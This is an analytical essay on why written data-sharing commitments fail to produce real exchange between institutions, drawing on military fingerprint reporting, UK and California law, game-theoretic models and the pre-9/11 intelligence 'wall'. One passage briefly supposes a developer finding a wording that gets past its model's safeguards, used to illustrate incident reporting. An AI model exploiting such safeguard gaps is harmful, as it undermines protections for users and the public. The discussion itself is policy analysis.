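# Why written data-sharing commitments often fail to produce actual information exchange between institutions

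## What a data-sharing commitment promises and where exchange can stop

A data-sharing commitment is a text that promises or requires that one institution pass data to another. It can be a statute, a treaty, a memorandum of understanding, a contract, a policy or a public pledge. Police forces, tax offices, hospitals and intelligence agencies work under such commitments. In recent years, the companies that develop the most advanced ("frontier") AI models have also promised to share what they find when they test their models and to report what goes wrong in use. Exchange happens only when the data reaches someone who can use it, and the data often doesn't get that far even when the commitment is clear and undisputed.

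The US armed forces' failure to send criminal records to the FBI is unusually well measured. Military investigators who look into a service member for a listed offence, such as assault, must send the FBI a fingerprint card and later a "final disposition report" on how the case ended. The Defense Department's inspector general put that duty in writing in March 1987. Ten years later, the same office sampled the files and found that the Army had failed to send fingerprint cards in about 82% of its cases, the Navy in 83% and the Air Force in 38%. For 2015 and 2016, the services did better but still had not sent 601 of 2,502 required cards (24%) or 780 of 2,502 final reports (31%). *Statement of Glenn A. Fine* (2017), Senate testimony by the department's acting inspector general, gives these figures. The services did not contest the duty, and they accepted all the recommendations in Fine's latest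 review.

One missing record concerned Devin Kelley, an airman with a 2012 conviction for assault. The Air Force had four opportunities to send his fingerprints and missed all four, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation into the United States Air Force's Failure to Submit* (2018). The record should have stopped him from buying guns, but he bought them from licensed dealers, and in November 2017 he killed 26 people at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas. Air Force Times' *Air Force failed four times to prevent last year's Texas church shooting* (2018) reported that investigators found little to explain the failure beyond heavy caseloads, staff turnover and inexperienced agents. Secrecy and rivalry, which are often blamed when agencies withhold data, do not seem to have contributed much.

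### What each kind of commitment leaves open

A complete data-sharing commitment would specify what data will be sent, when, to whom and in what form, and would name someone to check that it was sent, but few commitments do all of this.

The weakest kind of commitment in law is a permission to share. Section 68 of the UK's Serious Crime Act 2007 provides that a public authority "may" disclose information to prevent fraud, as a member of a specified anti-fraud organisation. The section fixes the purpose and the channel, but the authority decides whether to send anything, what to send and when. An authority that sends nothing breaks no rule, so there is no compliance to check. The Law Commission's *Data Sharing between Public Bodies* (2014), which drew on 87 written responses and some 50 meetings, found that most British data-sharing powers are of this type. The Commission, which reviews the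 law of England and Wales, also noted that because a would-be recipient cannot compel disclosure, any agreement tends to reflect the data holder's stronger position.

A duty to report settles much more. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or sooner if death or injury is imminent. The report must include the nature and date of the incident and whether it involved the use of a frontier model. The developer still has to judge whether an event meets the conditions for reporting. The duty also covers only the report from the developer to the state. The state may pass reports on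 to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but does not have to. Members of the public cannot get the contents through records requests, the news outlet CalMatters (2025) reported, and the state's own report on incidents starts only in 2027.

Under a right of access, the recipient has to ask for the information. The UK's National Audit Act 1983 entitles the state auditor to "such documents as he may reasonably require". He has to know that a document exists before he can ask for it, and the two sides can disagree about what is reasonable. The Children Act 1989 allows wider exceptions. Children's services can ask health, education and housing bodies for help, and those bodies must comply unless the request conflicts with their other duties or unduly prejudices their work. Marion Oswald of the University of Winchester told the Law Commission that inconsistency was inevitable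 because each authority would apply its own attitude to risk.

Signatories can make a voluntary pledge as vague as they like, though it can also be as precise as a statute. In March 2025, for example, leading AI developers agreed to exchange safety-relevant information. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes the agreement in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Unless a pledge names an outside party to check compliance, only the signatories know whether anyone has kept it.

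The military's fingerprint rule named the data, the form and the recipient, but precision alone does not explain the military's record. For most of the rule's existence, no one reliably checked that it was followed, and it depended on busy people to handle each item.

### Seven places to lose an item

For any one item to have an effect, seven things have to happen.

1. **Someone notices it.** California's 15 days run from discovery, so an incident that a developer never discovers never becomes due. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, in its analysis of the bill, counted the days from the incident itself, which is a stricter clock if anyone could enforce it.

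2. **They see that it matters to another body.** British police chiefs told the Law Commission that agencies with different remits often fail to understand what the requesting agency needs. A fire service added that holders rarely hear what became of the data they sent, so they do not learn its value.

3. **They know that they may send it.** The UK's Department for Work and Pensions alone had more than 60 statutory powers to disclose information, spread over more than 20 pieces of legislation. Staff can also believe in a bar that is wider than the real one, as many US agents did with the "wall" between intelligence and criminal investigations before September 2001.

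4. **They get clearance.** The gatekeeper, the office whose approval is needed, may be a lawyer, a manager or a data protection officer. The UK Insolvency Service's intelligence team looked at sharing with anti-fraud organisations under the same Section 68. Its legal advice raised the possibility that an older companies law prohibited this outright. Home Office officials could not clarify the wording, a barrister's opinion would have cost too much, and the team dropped the idea.

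5. **They put it in usable form.** The FBI can reject an inked fingerprint card for poor quality. Fine recommended wider use of electronic scanners for this reason.

6. **They deliver it to a person who can act.** In the National Health Service this can mean building a separate relationship with each hospital, surgery and professional group, because no single point of access exists.

7. **That person acts.** A mechanism for receiving reports does not supply the staff to deal with them, as the Frontier Model Forum points out.

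In a hypothetical example with made-up numbers, suppose that a make of infusion pump develops 1,000 faults a year in a country's hospitals, that the medical device regulator would want to hear of every one, and that each step succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others. Staff notice 800 of the faults, realise that 640 of these would interest the regulator, and know that they may report 512. Managers clear about 410, and about 328 go into a form the regulator can use. About 262 reach an official with the power to act, and the official acts on about 210, or 21% of the original faults (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21).

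Now parliament passes a law that makes the third step certain, so that every member of staff knows that reporting is lawful. Six uncertain steps remain, so the overall success rate is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. About 52 more faults a year get through all seven steps, but nearly three-quarters still have no effect. For an overall rate of 80%, each of the seven steps would have to succeed about 97% of the time.

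This result depends heavily on the assumption that the steps are independent. Suppose instead that half the hospitals carry out every step perfectly and the other half manage only 60% at each. The average at each step is still 80%, but about 51% of faults now get through, almost all of them from the first group. In that situation, finding out which hospitals perform badly would help much more than a new general rule. The result also changes if staff can retry each failed step once. With the same odds on the retry, each step succeeds 96% of the time and about 75% of faults get through, provided that somebody notices the first failure.

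The model may also give the law too small a role. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, told the Law Commission that the obstacles were mostly cultural, or came from misunderstanding, distrust, tight budgets and incompatible computers, which is roughly consistent with the model. The Commission accepted much of this but replied that widespread misunderstanding can itself be a sign of bad law. That seems right. A clearer statute might reassure the gatekeeper as well as the front-line employee. If it made both steps certain, the illustrative share of faults that get a response would rise to 33%, which is a real gain but still leaves most faults without one.

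Legal explanations for not sharing data need some care, because people give them for different reasons. PM-ISE, the US office that Congress set up to get agencies to share terrorism-related information, distinguishes these reasons in *A Legal and Policy Approach for Responsible Information Sharing*. When an official objects that "there's a legal problem", a statute may forbid the disclosure, often for good reason, such as to protect privacy, obey a court order or keep a source safe. The official may also be defending the agency's turf, or may not trust the other agency to handle the data lawfully. Sometimes a lawyer has only begun a review, and colleagues take this to mean that the answer is no. A new permission to share removes the first obstacle and may leave the others in place.

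### On request or automatically

A data holder can share on request, sending data only when someone asks for a specific item, or automatically, sending defined data at set times or when set events occur. The London Fire Brigade complained to the Law Commission that the phrase "data sharing" hides this difference because it covers both one-off disclosures of personal data without consent and routine, automated ones.

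Requests suit sensitive material because the holder can weigh each case and refuse what the recipient does not need. However, the recipient must already suspect that the data exists, and relevance, legality and clearance must be decided every time. The designers of an automatic scheme settle those questions once. In the pump example, this would leave four of the seven steps uncertain, and news of 41% of faults would get through. Automatic schemes have their own failings, most obviously too many low-value reports and the exposure of people whose data nobody needed.

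The fingerprint duty was automatic in this sense, since an investigation triggered it without a request from the FBI, but a person still had to remember to carry it out. The Air Force's Office of Special Investigations had the best compliance in the 2017 review, and WGBH's *Crime reporting failures persist across all the Pentagon's armed services* (2017) describes one likely reason: the office's case-tracking program would not let anyone close a case until a supervisor certified that the records had gone to the FBI. The office also had accurate guidelines, trained staff and several layers of oversight, so the software alone does not explain its compliance.

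The DoD Office of Inspector General's later *Evaluation of DoD Law Enforcement Organization Submissions of Criminal History Information* (2020) found that military law enforcement had made the required submissions "with some exceptions", and that most organisations had added supervisory reviews and training. It covered January 2015 to February 2018, which includes the two years for which the earlier review had found about a quarter of the cards missing. Some of the improvement may therefore come from old records sent late.

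### Sharing, reporting and response

In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, terms that people in AI policy often use interchangeably. It defines information sharing as the ongoing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. This exchange runs in several directions, usually needs no triggering event and depends heavily on trust. Incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated government body that a qualifying incident has occurred. It is one-way, due within a set period after the incident and generally required by law. Incident response is the real-time work of containing an incident, limiting the damage and recovering from it, done mainly by the affected developer's own teams.

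Suppose a developer discovers a way of wording requests that gets past its model's safeguards. Telling other developers about the flaw is information sharing. If someone uses the flaw to cause harm above the legal threshold, the developer must file an incident report with the state. Blocking the accounts involved and repairing the safeguard is incident response. A company can do any one of these well and neglect the others, and a report filed with the state on time may not help another developer whose model has the same flaw.

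The Forum wants voluntary sharing kept separate from mandatory reporting, arguing that a company will limit what it shares if taking part in a sharing forum exposes it to reporting duties. It would also leave near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, mainly to voluntary channels, because it says broad mandatory triggers bury serious reports under trivial ones. Both arguments are plausible, but they suit the Forum's members, who would bear the reporting duties, and the brief gives no figures for either. In slides of the same title for a workshop at the US standards agency NIST two days later, the Frontier Model Forum stated that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting. Under this arrangement, a developer that judges an event to be below the reporting threshold does not have to tell the state, and other developers hear of it only if that developer chooses to tell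 them.

### What the evidence can measure

Counting statutes and signed agreements measures promises. Audits and usage records measure messages sent, but often do not explain the gaps. The Daily Herald's *Pentagon* article noted, for example, that the 2017 fingerprint review did not determine why the services had failed. Researchers can measure whether data arrives by requesting data that someone has promised to provide. When a rule changes, they can compare the flow of data before and after. Surveys record what the people involved believe is stopping them. Official inquiries can trace an item through to what the recipient did with it, but governments tend to order them after disasters, so they provide little evidence of how often exchange works. Messages that recipients use are the hardest to count. Jackson's (2014) RAND Corporation study, *How Do We Know What Information Sharing Is Really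 Worth?*, recommended judging sharing programmes by their outcomes, such as crimes solved or attacks prevented, and found little literature that had tried to evaluate such programmes.

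## Theory: what an institution gains and loses by sharing

The Air Force had nothing obvious to gain by keeping fingerprint cards from the FBI. Other institutions withhold data because sharing would leave them worse off, and lawyers and economists have tried to work out when that happens. Much of their work starts from the problem that the institution sending the data bears most of the burden, while others get most of the benefit.

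### Influence and autonomy

By 2010, US intelligence agencies had spent most of a decade under laws and presidential orders to share information, but they still held back. In *Share and Share Alike* (2010), Nathan Sales, a law professor who had worked on the issue at the Justice and Homeland Security departments, argued that Congress and the President had removed legal barriers but left the agencies' incentives unchanged. In his account, an agency seeks influence over the President and other senior officials, and autonomy to pursue its own priorities.

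Sharing threatens an agency's influence because the recipient may get the credit. If the CIA combines an FBI tip with its own data and produces a better assessment, the President may come to rely more on the CIA and less on the FBI. Sales therefore treats influence as a zero-sum contest, or nearly so. The CIA would accept a swap of data with the FBI only if it expected to gain more than the FBI did, whereas a private firm would accept any swap that left it better off. The CIA can't judge this well, because it hasn't seen the FBI's data and doesn't know how the FBI would use the CIA's.

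Taken literally, this rule makes every swap impossible, because each agency would have to gain more than the other. But Sales acknowledges that agencies do barter some data, so their interests can't be wholly opposed.

Sharing information threatens an institution's autonomy because it can alert a rival to an operation that the rival could then interfere with. Sales imagines an employee of the US nuclear regulator who spies for Russia. The CIA would want to keep him in place and use him to feed Moscow false information, while the FBI would want to prosecute him, which would make the case public. Whichever agency found him first would have a reason not to tell the other. In October 1942, officers of the CIA's wartime predecessor broke into the Spanish embassy in Washington to copy a cipher tape. When the FBI learned of the operation, its director, J. Edgar Hoover, sent agents to the embassy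 with lights and sirens on to arrest the officers.

Institutions that want autonomy don't always try to expand. The FBI resisted taking on drug investigations for years because its leaders feared that an intractable problem would damage its reputation.

Sales calls his evidence anecdotal and his conclusions tentative because much of the record is classified. He lists several motives the CIA might have had for not telling the FBI that a future 9/11 hijacker had entered the country, but he cannot show that any of them was decisive. His account makes deliberate withholding plausible, but we can't tell from it how much of the withholding was deliberate.

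### Three comparisons and their remedies

Sales compares an agency's data to a trade secret, such as a restaurant's recipe, which is worth most while competitors lack it. Classification rules let an agency keep outsiders from seeing its data. The agency can also share data on the condition that the recipient not pass it on, much as a firm licenses a secret under a confidentiality agreement.

Sales uses this comparison to propose treating data more like a patent. An agency would get credit or payment for its data only after publishing it to other agencies, or at least listing a summary in a searchable index. Others could then use the data without permission if they paid a royalty. He rejects simply abolishing agencies' ownership of data, because an agency that paid to collect intelligence and got nothing for it would collect less.

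It is hard to reward agencies enough to make them share information. Intelligence reports already credit other agencies in footnotes, yet agencies still withhold information. Joint authorship is a weak reward if ten agencies share it. Sales suggests letting agencies buy and sell information for cash, but concedes that a buyer could hardly price information it had not seen.

Sales also compares withholding to a dominant firm's refusal to deal with a competitor. Microsoft once threatened to cancel the Apple version of its Office software to strengthen its position in the web browser market. Sales suggests that the National Security Agency may likewise have refused to give the FBI transcripts of intercepted foreign calls in order to protect its lead in that kind of intelligence. Agencies can also divide the field between them and agree to stay out of each other's areas.

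One remedy, borrowed from competition law, is a regulator with real powers to make agencies share. PM-ISE, the office for sharing terrorism-related information, had almost none, and Sales would consider letting its head demand withheld data, cut budgets and block promotions. Agencies could also bring complaints against one another, and the first to confess to an agreement not to share could escape punishment. But an agency can't complain about data it doesn't know exists. The regulator would also need the President's support against powerful agency heads, who might respond to a ban on withholding by lobbying for exemptions.

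Finally, individual officials risk more by sharing than they stand to gain. An analyst whose shared data helps another agency may get a thank-you, but if the data leaks, the analyst may lose a promotion or a job, and in some cases could face prosecution. Disclosing a company's proprietary information without legal authority, for example, can bring a year in prison. When the law is unclear, officials share much less than they think it allows. An FBI supervisor's warning in the 1990s that sharing could be a "career stopper" fits this pattern.

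Sales proposes bonuses and promotions for people who share, and performance reviews that count how often other analysts cite someone's work. He would also have Congress or government lawyers state clearly what officials may send. He thinks even a restrictive rule could increase sharing if it were clear, because officials would no longer withhold information just because they were unsure whether they could send it.

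Withholding information can also reduce an agency's autonomy. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress placed a new Director of National Intelligence above the CIA. Sales answers this objection by arguing that a whole agency shares the burden of a reorganisation, while the official who approves a disclosure bears the risk alone.

Sales describes his remedies as a thought experiment and does not endorse any of them. He is writing about peers exchanging strategic analysis rather than operational plans. He accepts that agencies are sometimes right to withhold information, for instance to protect an informant, but wants the agency's own interests to influence that decision as little as possible.

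### A game between two developers

Sharing can fail even when neither side minds the other's success. Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each discover a flaw in their own models' safeguards. When one sends a report to the other, the sender loses 3, in staff time, legal review and embarrassment, and the receiver gains 5. The numbers are made up and the units don't matter. In the table, A's result comes first.

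| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 2, 2 | −3, 5 |
| **A withholds** | 5, −3 | 0, 0 |

Institutions A and B each gain 2 if both share. But each is better off by 3 if it withholds, whatever the other does, so both withhold and gain nothing. Signing a promise to share that nobody checks doesn't change any number in the table, so both still withhold.

If a developer that withholds a report pays a penalty F with probability p, sharing is worthwhile only if the expected penalty, p × F, is at least 3, the cost of sending the report. If inspectors catch one withheld report in ten, the penalty must be at least 30. If they catch one in a hundred, it must be at least 300, so even a large penalty can be too small when inspectors rarely catch withholding.

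Repeated dealings can replace the penalty. Suppose the developers exchange reports every quarter, and each stops sharing for good if it catches the other withholding. Let d be the chance that a developer catches the other in a given quarter, and let δ, the discount factor, be the weight each puts on the next quarter relative to this one. If both keep sharing, each developer's gains are worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1−δ).

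A developer that withholds once saves 3 now. With probability d, it also loses everything it would have gained from the next quarter onwards, which is worth 2δ/(1−δ) today. Sharing therefore holds if

d × 2δ/(1−δ) ≥ 3, or d ≥ 3(1−δ)/(2δ).

At δ = 0.9, the chance of detection must be at least about 17%. At δ = 0.7, it must be at least about 64%, and below δ = 0.6 even certain detection is not enough. The discount factor δ includes the chance that the relationship will survive, so a developer that expects to be overtaken by a competitor or acquired has less reason to maintain the arrangement.

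Even 17% may be hard to reach, because a withheld report is hard to detect. A partner that receives nothing can't tell whether the other developer hid a flaw, failed to find it or had none. Acting on suspicion can also end an arrangement in which both developers are sharing. If false accusations do this in 5% of quarters, future cooperation is worth less to both, and the chance that withholding ends the arrangement has to reach about 29% for sharing to hold.

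Rivalry of the kind Sales describes also raises the necessary detection chance. If each developer counts every unit the other gains as a loss of 0.2 to itself, the necessary chance (without false accusations) rises from 17% to about 28%. If it counts each unit as a full loss, mutual sharing is worth nothing to it, so the threat to end sharing has no force. Only an outside penalty or payment could then lead the developers to share.

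Some reports should not be shared. Suppose that a report describes an attack that no one can yet stop, and that the expected harm to the sender from a leak is 4. The sender now loses 7 in total by sharing the report and the receiver still gains only 5, so the two developers together do better if the sender keeps it. An expected penalty of 5 for withholding would lead to the right result, because the sender would share ordinary reports but keep this one and accept the penalty. An expected penalty of 8 would make the sender share both kinds.

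This sorting works only if the harm falls on the sender. If a leak would hurt the public instead, a developer that considered only harm to itself would send the report to avoid the penalty. An exemption for dangerous reports would help, but it would also give developers a reason to call ordinary reports dangerous, so it matters who decides which reports are exempt.

### Economic models of sharing security information

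Economists built fuller models in the early 2000s, when the US government was encouraging companies to join Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), industry bodies whose members exchange information about computer break-ins and how to stop them. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) modeled two firms, each spending money to protect its own set of data. The spending reduces the chance of a breach, with diminishing returns. If one firm shares what it has learned, part of its spending also protects the other. In the model, neither firm profits when the other suffers a breach, so a wish to see a competitor fail can't explain the results.

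If an outside body enforces the sharing at no cost, both firms gain. In the simplest version of the model, a unit of useful knowledge from the other firm protects as well as a unit of the firm's own spending. If each firm would spend 10 alone and must now share half of what it learns, each spends about 6.7 and gets the equivalent of 3.3 from the other. Each then has the same protection for a third less money. In other versions, security can go up or down, but each firm's total expected cost, including losses from breaches, always falls.

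When the firms decide for themselves how much to share, the only equilibrium is that neither shares anything. This result is stronger than the one in the two-developer game because sending information costs nothing in this model. Neither firm shares because a firm that receives more information spends less on its own security and then has less to offer in return. Even when the level of sharing is fixed, each firm ignores the protection that its spending gives the other, so the two together would gain if either spent slightly more.

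Gordon and colleagues propose charging each firm for the other's actual losses and paying it a subsidy equal to the losses the other would expect if both firms behaved ideally. Each firm then has a reason to minimise the total cost to both. The scheme requires someone to verify every loss and to know how well each firm's security spending works, which would be difficult for an industry body. As evidence that voluntary sharing was not working well, Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified no one after a security incident and fewer than 10% said it notified an ISAC. Free riding, meaning the use of what others share while contributing nothing, could explain these figures, but so could fear of publicity or not knowing that the ISACs existed.

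Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful result by taking customers into account. In their model, two firms sell competing products. Each chooses how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then sets its price. Sharing carries a leakage cost, because news of a firm's breaches may get out and drive customers away. In January 2003, for example, Next Generation Software Services accused CERT, a government-sponsored reporting centre, of passing the company's vulnerability reports to third parties, and it eventually cut ties with the centre. But sharing can also increase demand for a firm's products, because customers may have more confidence in a firm that learns from a competitor's experience.

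If the gain in demand is large enough, the firms share some information, though never all of it. When one shares more, the other shares more and also invests more in security, whereas Gordon and colleagues would expect it to invest less. Larger firms share more because their greater sales give them more to gain. Surprisingly, firms whose products are close substitutes also share more. Sharing raises demand for the competitor's product, so the competitor raises its price, and the firm that shared can then raise its own. Firms value this ability to raise prices more when price competition is fiercer, and customers may end up paying the higher prices.

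Gal-Or and Ghose's result depends heavily on their assumption that a firm sharing nothing would gain more from the demand created by a little sharing than it would lose through leaks. If sharing instead reduces demand for the other firm's product, firms in their model also end up sharing nothing. The choice between the two models therefore depends largely on an empirical question, whether customers notice and reward membership of a sharing body.

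A duty to report to an authority may not avoid the problem. Laube and Böhme (2016), in *The economics of mandatory security breach reporting to authorities*, modelled a regulator that can audit firms and punish those that fail to report. An audit can uncover an unreported breach but can't show whether the firm concealed it or never knew of it, so it is hard to find a level of punishment that does more good than harm. Punishing both cases alike also penalizes firms that looked for the breach and missed it, while punishing only proven concealment gives firms a reason not to look. California's duty to report AI incidents could also discourage firms from looking, since its 15 days run from discovery.

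A reporting duty can also distort how firms spend their security budgets. In *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities*, Laube and Böhme (2015) found that firms under such a duty would invest too much in detecting breaches and too little in preventing them, although some ways of enforcing it could shift their priorities towards prevention. They also identified conditions under which the duty leaves society better off.

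### When silence counts as bad news

In these models, a firm that says nothing suffers only if someone catches it. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each described conditions in which silence itself hurts the firm. Suppose every AI developer runs the same safety test, all scores from 0 to 100 are equally likely, and each developer can prove its score at no cost. If customers assume a silent developer is average, with a score of 50, every developer above 50 will publish. Customers should then assume the silent ones average 25, so every developer above 25 will publish. This continues until only a developer with the lowest possible score has nothing to lose by staying silent.

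If this argument held generally, written commitments would hardly matter, because institutions would disclose to avoid suspicion. The argument fails when disclosure has a cost. If publishing costs a developer as much as losing 10 points would, developers who score below 20 stay silent. It also fails when customers can't check the published score or don't notice that one is missing.

For safety data, the most important failure is probably that outsiders don't know whether there is anything to disclose. Suppose half of all developers never ran the test and can't prove that they didn't. Customers then have to allow for the possibility that a silent developer might be perfectly good. If publication is free and the spread of scores is the same, any developer that scores below about 41 does better by keeping quiet.

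Incident reports are harder still, because a developer can publish an incident but can't easily prove that it had none. If customers punish reported incidents and forgive silence, the developer that looks hardest for problems and reports them honestly may be punished most. A commitment to publish the results of a named test by a fixed date partly avoids this problem, because everyone knows what is missing if the date passes without them. A commitment to share "relevant" findings does not, because outsiders can't tell whether a silent developer found nothing relevant or withheld what it found.

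### Sharing between states

Governments that exchange intelligence have no court to enforce the bargain and often cannot check what they receive. The political scientist James Walsh treats mistrust as the central problem, since a partner may exaggerate its intelligence, withhold the important part or pass on what it gets in return. He argues that formal agreements and shared institutions often do too little to address this. Some states rely instead on hierarchy, in which the stronger government gains the right to supervise the weaker one's intelligence work and offers protection or other benefits in exchange. In the two-developer game's terms, supervision raises the chance of detection. It also reduces the supervised party's autonomy, which few governments, and presumably few companies, would accept from an equal.

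Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, also political scientists, give more weight to the protection of sources. A government may have proof that another state is breaking a nuclear agreement but withhold it because disclosure would reveal how it was obtained. They argue that an international body that can keep such intelligence confidential can obtain what governments would otherwise withhold. Their leading example is the International Atomic Energy Agency.

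A trusted intermediary of this kind receives reports, protects them and passes on what others need, which reduces what the sender loses by sharing. This can matter more than better policing. If protection reduced the loss from sending a report in the game from 3 to 1, the necessary detection chance at δ = 0.9 would drop from 17% to about 3%. Safe harbours in aviation also reduce this loss by waiving some penalties for people who report.

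When an agency refuses to share intelligence, it can be hard for an outsider to tell whether it is protecting its sources or its position against rivals. A US government report meant to ease the sharing of foreign intelligence still accepted that foreign partners could forbid recipients to pass it on. Sales suspects that such terms suit the American agency that signs them, because they keep the data from its domestic rivals. He also recognises that a foreign government may stop supplying intelligence if the recipient spreads it too widely.

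### Predictions that evidence could refute

These theories can explain almost any refusal after the fact. Nobody directly observes what a data holder gains and loses by sharing, so one can always suppose that the losses outweighed the gains. Useful tests compare cases that differ in one condition but are otherwise similar.

The military's fingerprint records count against the idea that competition for influence and turf explains most withholding. If it did, institutions should share readily with bodies that don't compete with them, and the services and the FBI were not rivals over those records. Sales's argument about careers fits better, because an investigator had little to gain from sending a card and, for most of the period, little to fear from forgetting to send it.

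The two-developer game predicts that a promise nobody checks has no effect. If people who have signed such a promise hand over data much more often than similar people who have not, the game leaves out something important, perhaps professional pride or a dislike of breaking one's word. The game also predicts that developers will exchange more data when detection improves or when sending data becomes easier. If a rule did either and the flow of data did not change, that would suggest that incentives were not the main obstacle and that the data was getting lost at some other step.

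The two models of voluntary sharing between firms predict opposite changes in a firm's own security spending after it joins a sharing body. Spending should fall if Gordon and colleagues' simplest case is right and rise if Gal-Or and Ghose are right. Substantial sharing that lasted for years without payments or penalties would be hard to reconcile with Gordon and colleagues' model. A finding that firms with close competitors share least would count against Gal-Or and Ghose's.

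If the disclosure argument is right, developers should rarely withhold results when outsiders know that a test took place and can verify the result, and should withhold them often otherwise. If developers often withheld results from tests that everyone knew they had run, and customers and governments treated them no worse for it, the assumption that silence is penalized would be false.

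## Official inquiries into intelligence agencies

Sales listed motives the CIA might have had for not telling the FBI about a future hijacker, but he couldn't find out which of them, if any, had mattered. After the attacks of September 2001, official investigators read the classified cables, checked computer logs to see who had opened each one, and questioned the people involved. The main inquiries were by the 9/11 Commission, an independent body that Congress created in 2002, and the inspectors general of the CIA and the Justice Department. The investigators found the career worries that Sales describes, but little proof that rivalry had stopped any particular message. They also found that many officials had held back information because they mistakenly believed they were forbidden to share it.

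### How the "wall" went up

The FBI investigates crimes and gathers intelligence on foreign spies and terrorists inside the United States. Barbara Grewe's staff monograph for the Commission, *Legal Barriers to Information Sharing* (2004), traced the "wall" to this double role. In the 1970s, congressional investigators revealed that the Bureau had spied on political figures whom its director, J. Edgar Hoover, wanted to discredit. Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. Under the act, a special court can approve surveillance if the government shows probable cause that the target is an agent of a foreign power, whereas an ordinary criminal warrant requires probable cause of a crime.

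To keep prosecutors from using intelligence warrants to get around the need for criminal ones, the courts read the act as allowing surveillance only if its "primary purpose" was to obtain foreign intelligence, although the word "primary" did not appear in the act. If the special court thought prosecution had become the main aim, it could end the surveillance, and a trial court could throw out the evidence. The Justice Department concluded that agents could brief prosecutors on what they had learned, but prosecutors could not direct the surveillance.

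For some fifteen years, agents and prosecutors consulted each other informally. In 1994 the government prosecuted Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had spied for Moscow. FBI agents had consulted prosecutors many times during the investigation, and Richard Scruggs, acting head of the Justice Department's Office of Intelligence Policy and Review, feared that a judge would rule that the warrants had been misused and that Ames might escape conviction. Ames pleaded guilty, so no judge ruled on the matter. But Scruggs's office presented all the FBI's warrant applications to the special court, and on his own initiative he began requiring agents to get the office's approval before briefing prosecutors. The FBI's deputy director, Robert Bryant, told agents that breaking the new rule was a "career stopper".

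Scruggs wanted the Attorney General to make his arrangement official. A working group considered the request for months and rejected it. The procedures that Attorney General Janet Reno issued in July 1995 required the FBI to notify the Justice Department's Criminal Division when an intelligence investigation turned up facts that "reasonably indicate" a significant federal crime. The procedures limited the advice that prosecutors could give in return. They did not ban any sharing, did not mention contact between FBI agents, and did not apply to information that the CIA or the National Security Agency (NSA) had collected.

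Agents kept asking the FBI's lawyers for permission anyway. The lawyers passed the questions to Scruggs's office, which usually advised against contacting the Criminal Division. According to *Counterterrorism Evolves*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, the office could enforce a rule that the Attorney General had rejected because it threatened to stop taking the FBI's warrant requests to the court. Even Bryant wrongly believed that the 1995 procedures required the office's approval.

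Senior officials knew about the problem and failed to correct it. In June 1996, staff drafted a memorandum for Reno stating that the restrictive reading "was incorrect", but she apparently never sent it. A second working group considered a similar memorandum in 1997 and decided it would only amount to the Attorney General saying "And I really mean it this time". In 2000, Reno twice sent back a proposed reform because the parties were not unanimous, which in practice gave the gatekeeper a veto over changes to its own role. New York's federal prosecutors had more success in 1996, when they worked through concrete examples with the office. They found that the two sides had often misunderstood each other and that the prosecutors could do most of what they wanted under the existing procedures.

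The office's caution was partly justified. It saw itself first as an officer of the court and only second as the FBI's advocate, and the court did object to contacts with prosecutors. Even after Congress loosened the "primary purpose" test in 2001, the court unanimously rejected key parts of the department's plan for closer cooperation, and the government had to win the first appeal ever brought against a decision of the court. The office had judged the court correctly, but it also had good reason to be more cautious than the rules required, because it would have been blamed for a refused warrant but not for a lead that prosecutors never received.

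### How narrow rules became a general ban

The restrictions grew after 1999, and some new ones were binding. In 2000, the Justice Department admitted to the special court that many past applications contained errors, including false descriptions of how well the FBI had separated its intelligence and criminal work. The court already limited what agents could pass on from some surveillance of Osama bin Laden's network. It then tightened those limits and required everyone who saw the material to sign a form acknowledging them. One FBI supervisor called the form "a contempt letter", and agents began to fear losing their jobs if they shared any intelligence.

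Grewe's account shows officials extending each restriction well beyond the case that had prompted it.

| Restriction | What it was meant to cover | How officials applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General's procedures, July 1995 | Prosecutors' influence over FBI intelligence investigations | Agents asked the gatekeeper before telling prosecutors anything, and later kept intelligence from criminal agents too |
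| Special court's orders, from December 1999 | Information from specific warrants related to bin Laden | The FBI also restricted information from unrelated warrants |
| Warnings on NSA reports, from December 1999 | Reports from surveillance of three people overseas | The NSA marked all its reports on bin Laden, and in November 2000 all its counterterrorism reports |

The NSA said it put a warning on all the reports because sorting those that needed one from those that did not would have been laborious. Readers therefore had to ask permission to pass on any of them, including many that anyone could otherwise have shared. An analyst reading a report could not tell whether the law required its warning or the NSA had added it for convenience.

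### Two hijackers and one unsent message

Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi were two of the September 11 hijackers. The CIA had identified al-Mihdhar 20 months before the attacks. In late 1999, the NSA intercepted communications suggesting that an "operational cadre" was about to travel to Kuala Lumpur. It passed this information to the CIA and the FBI with only first names. The NSA's database held information that would have identified "Nawaf" as al-Hazmi, but nobody asked the agency to look.

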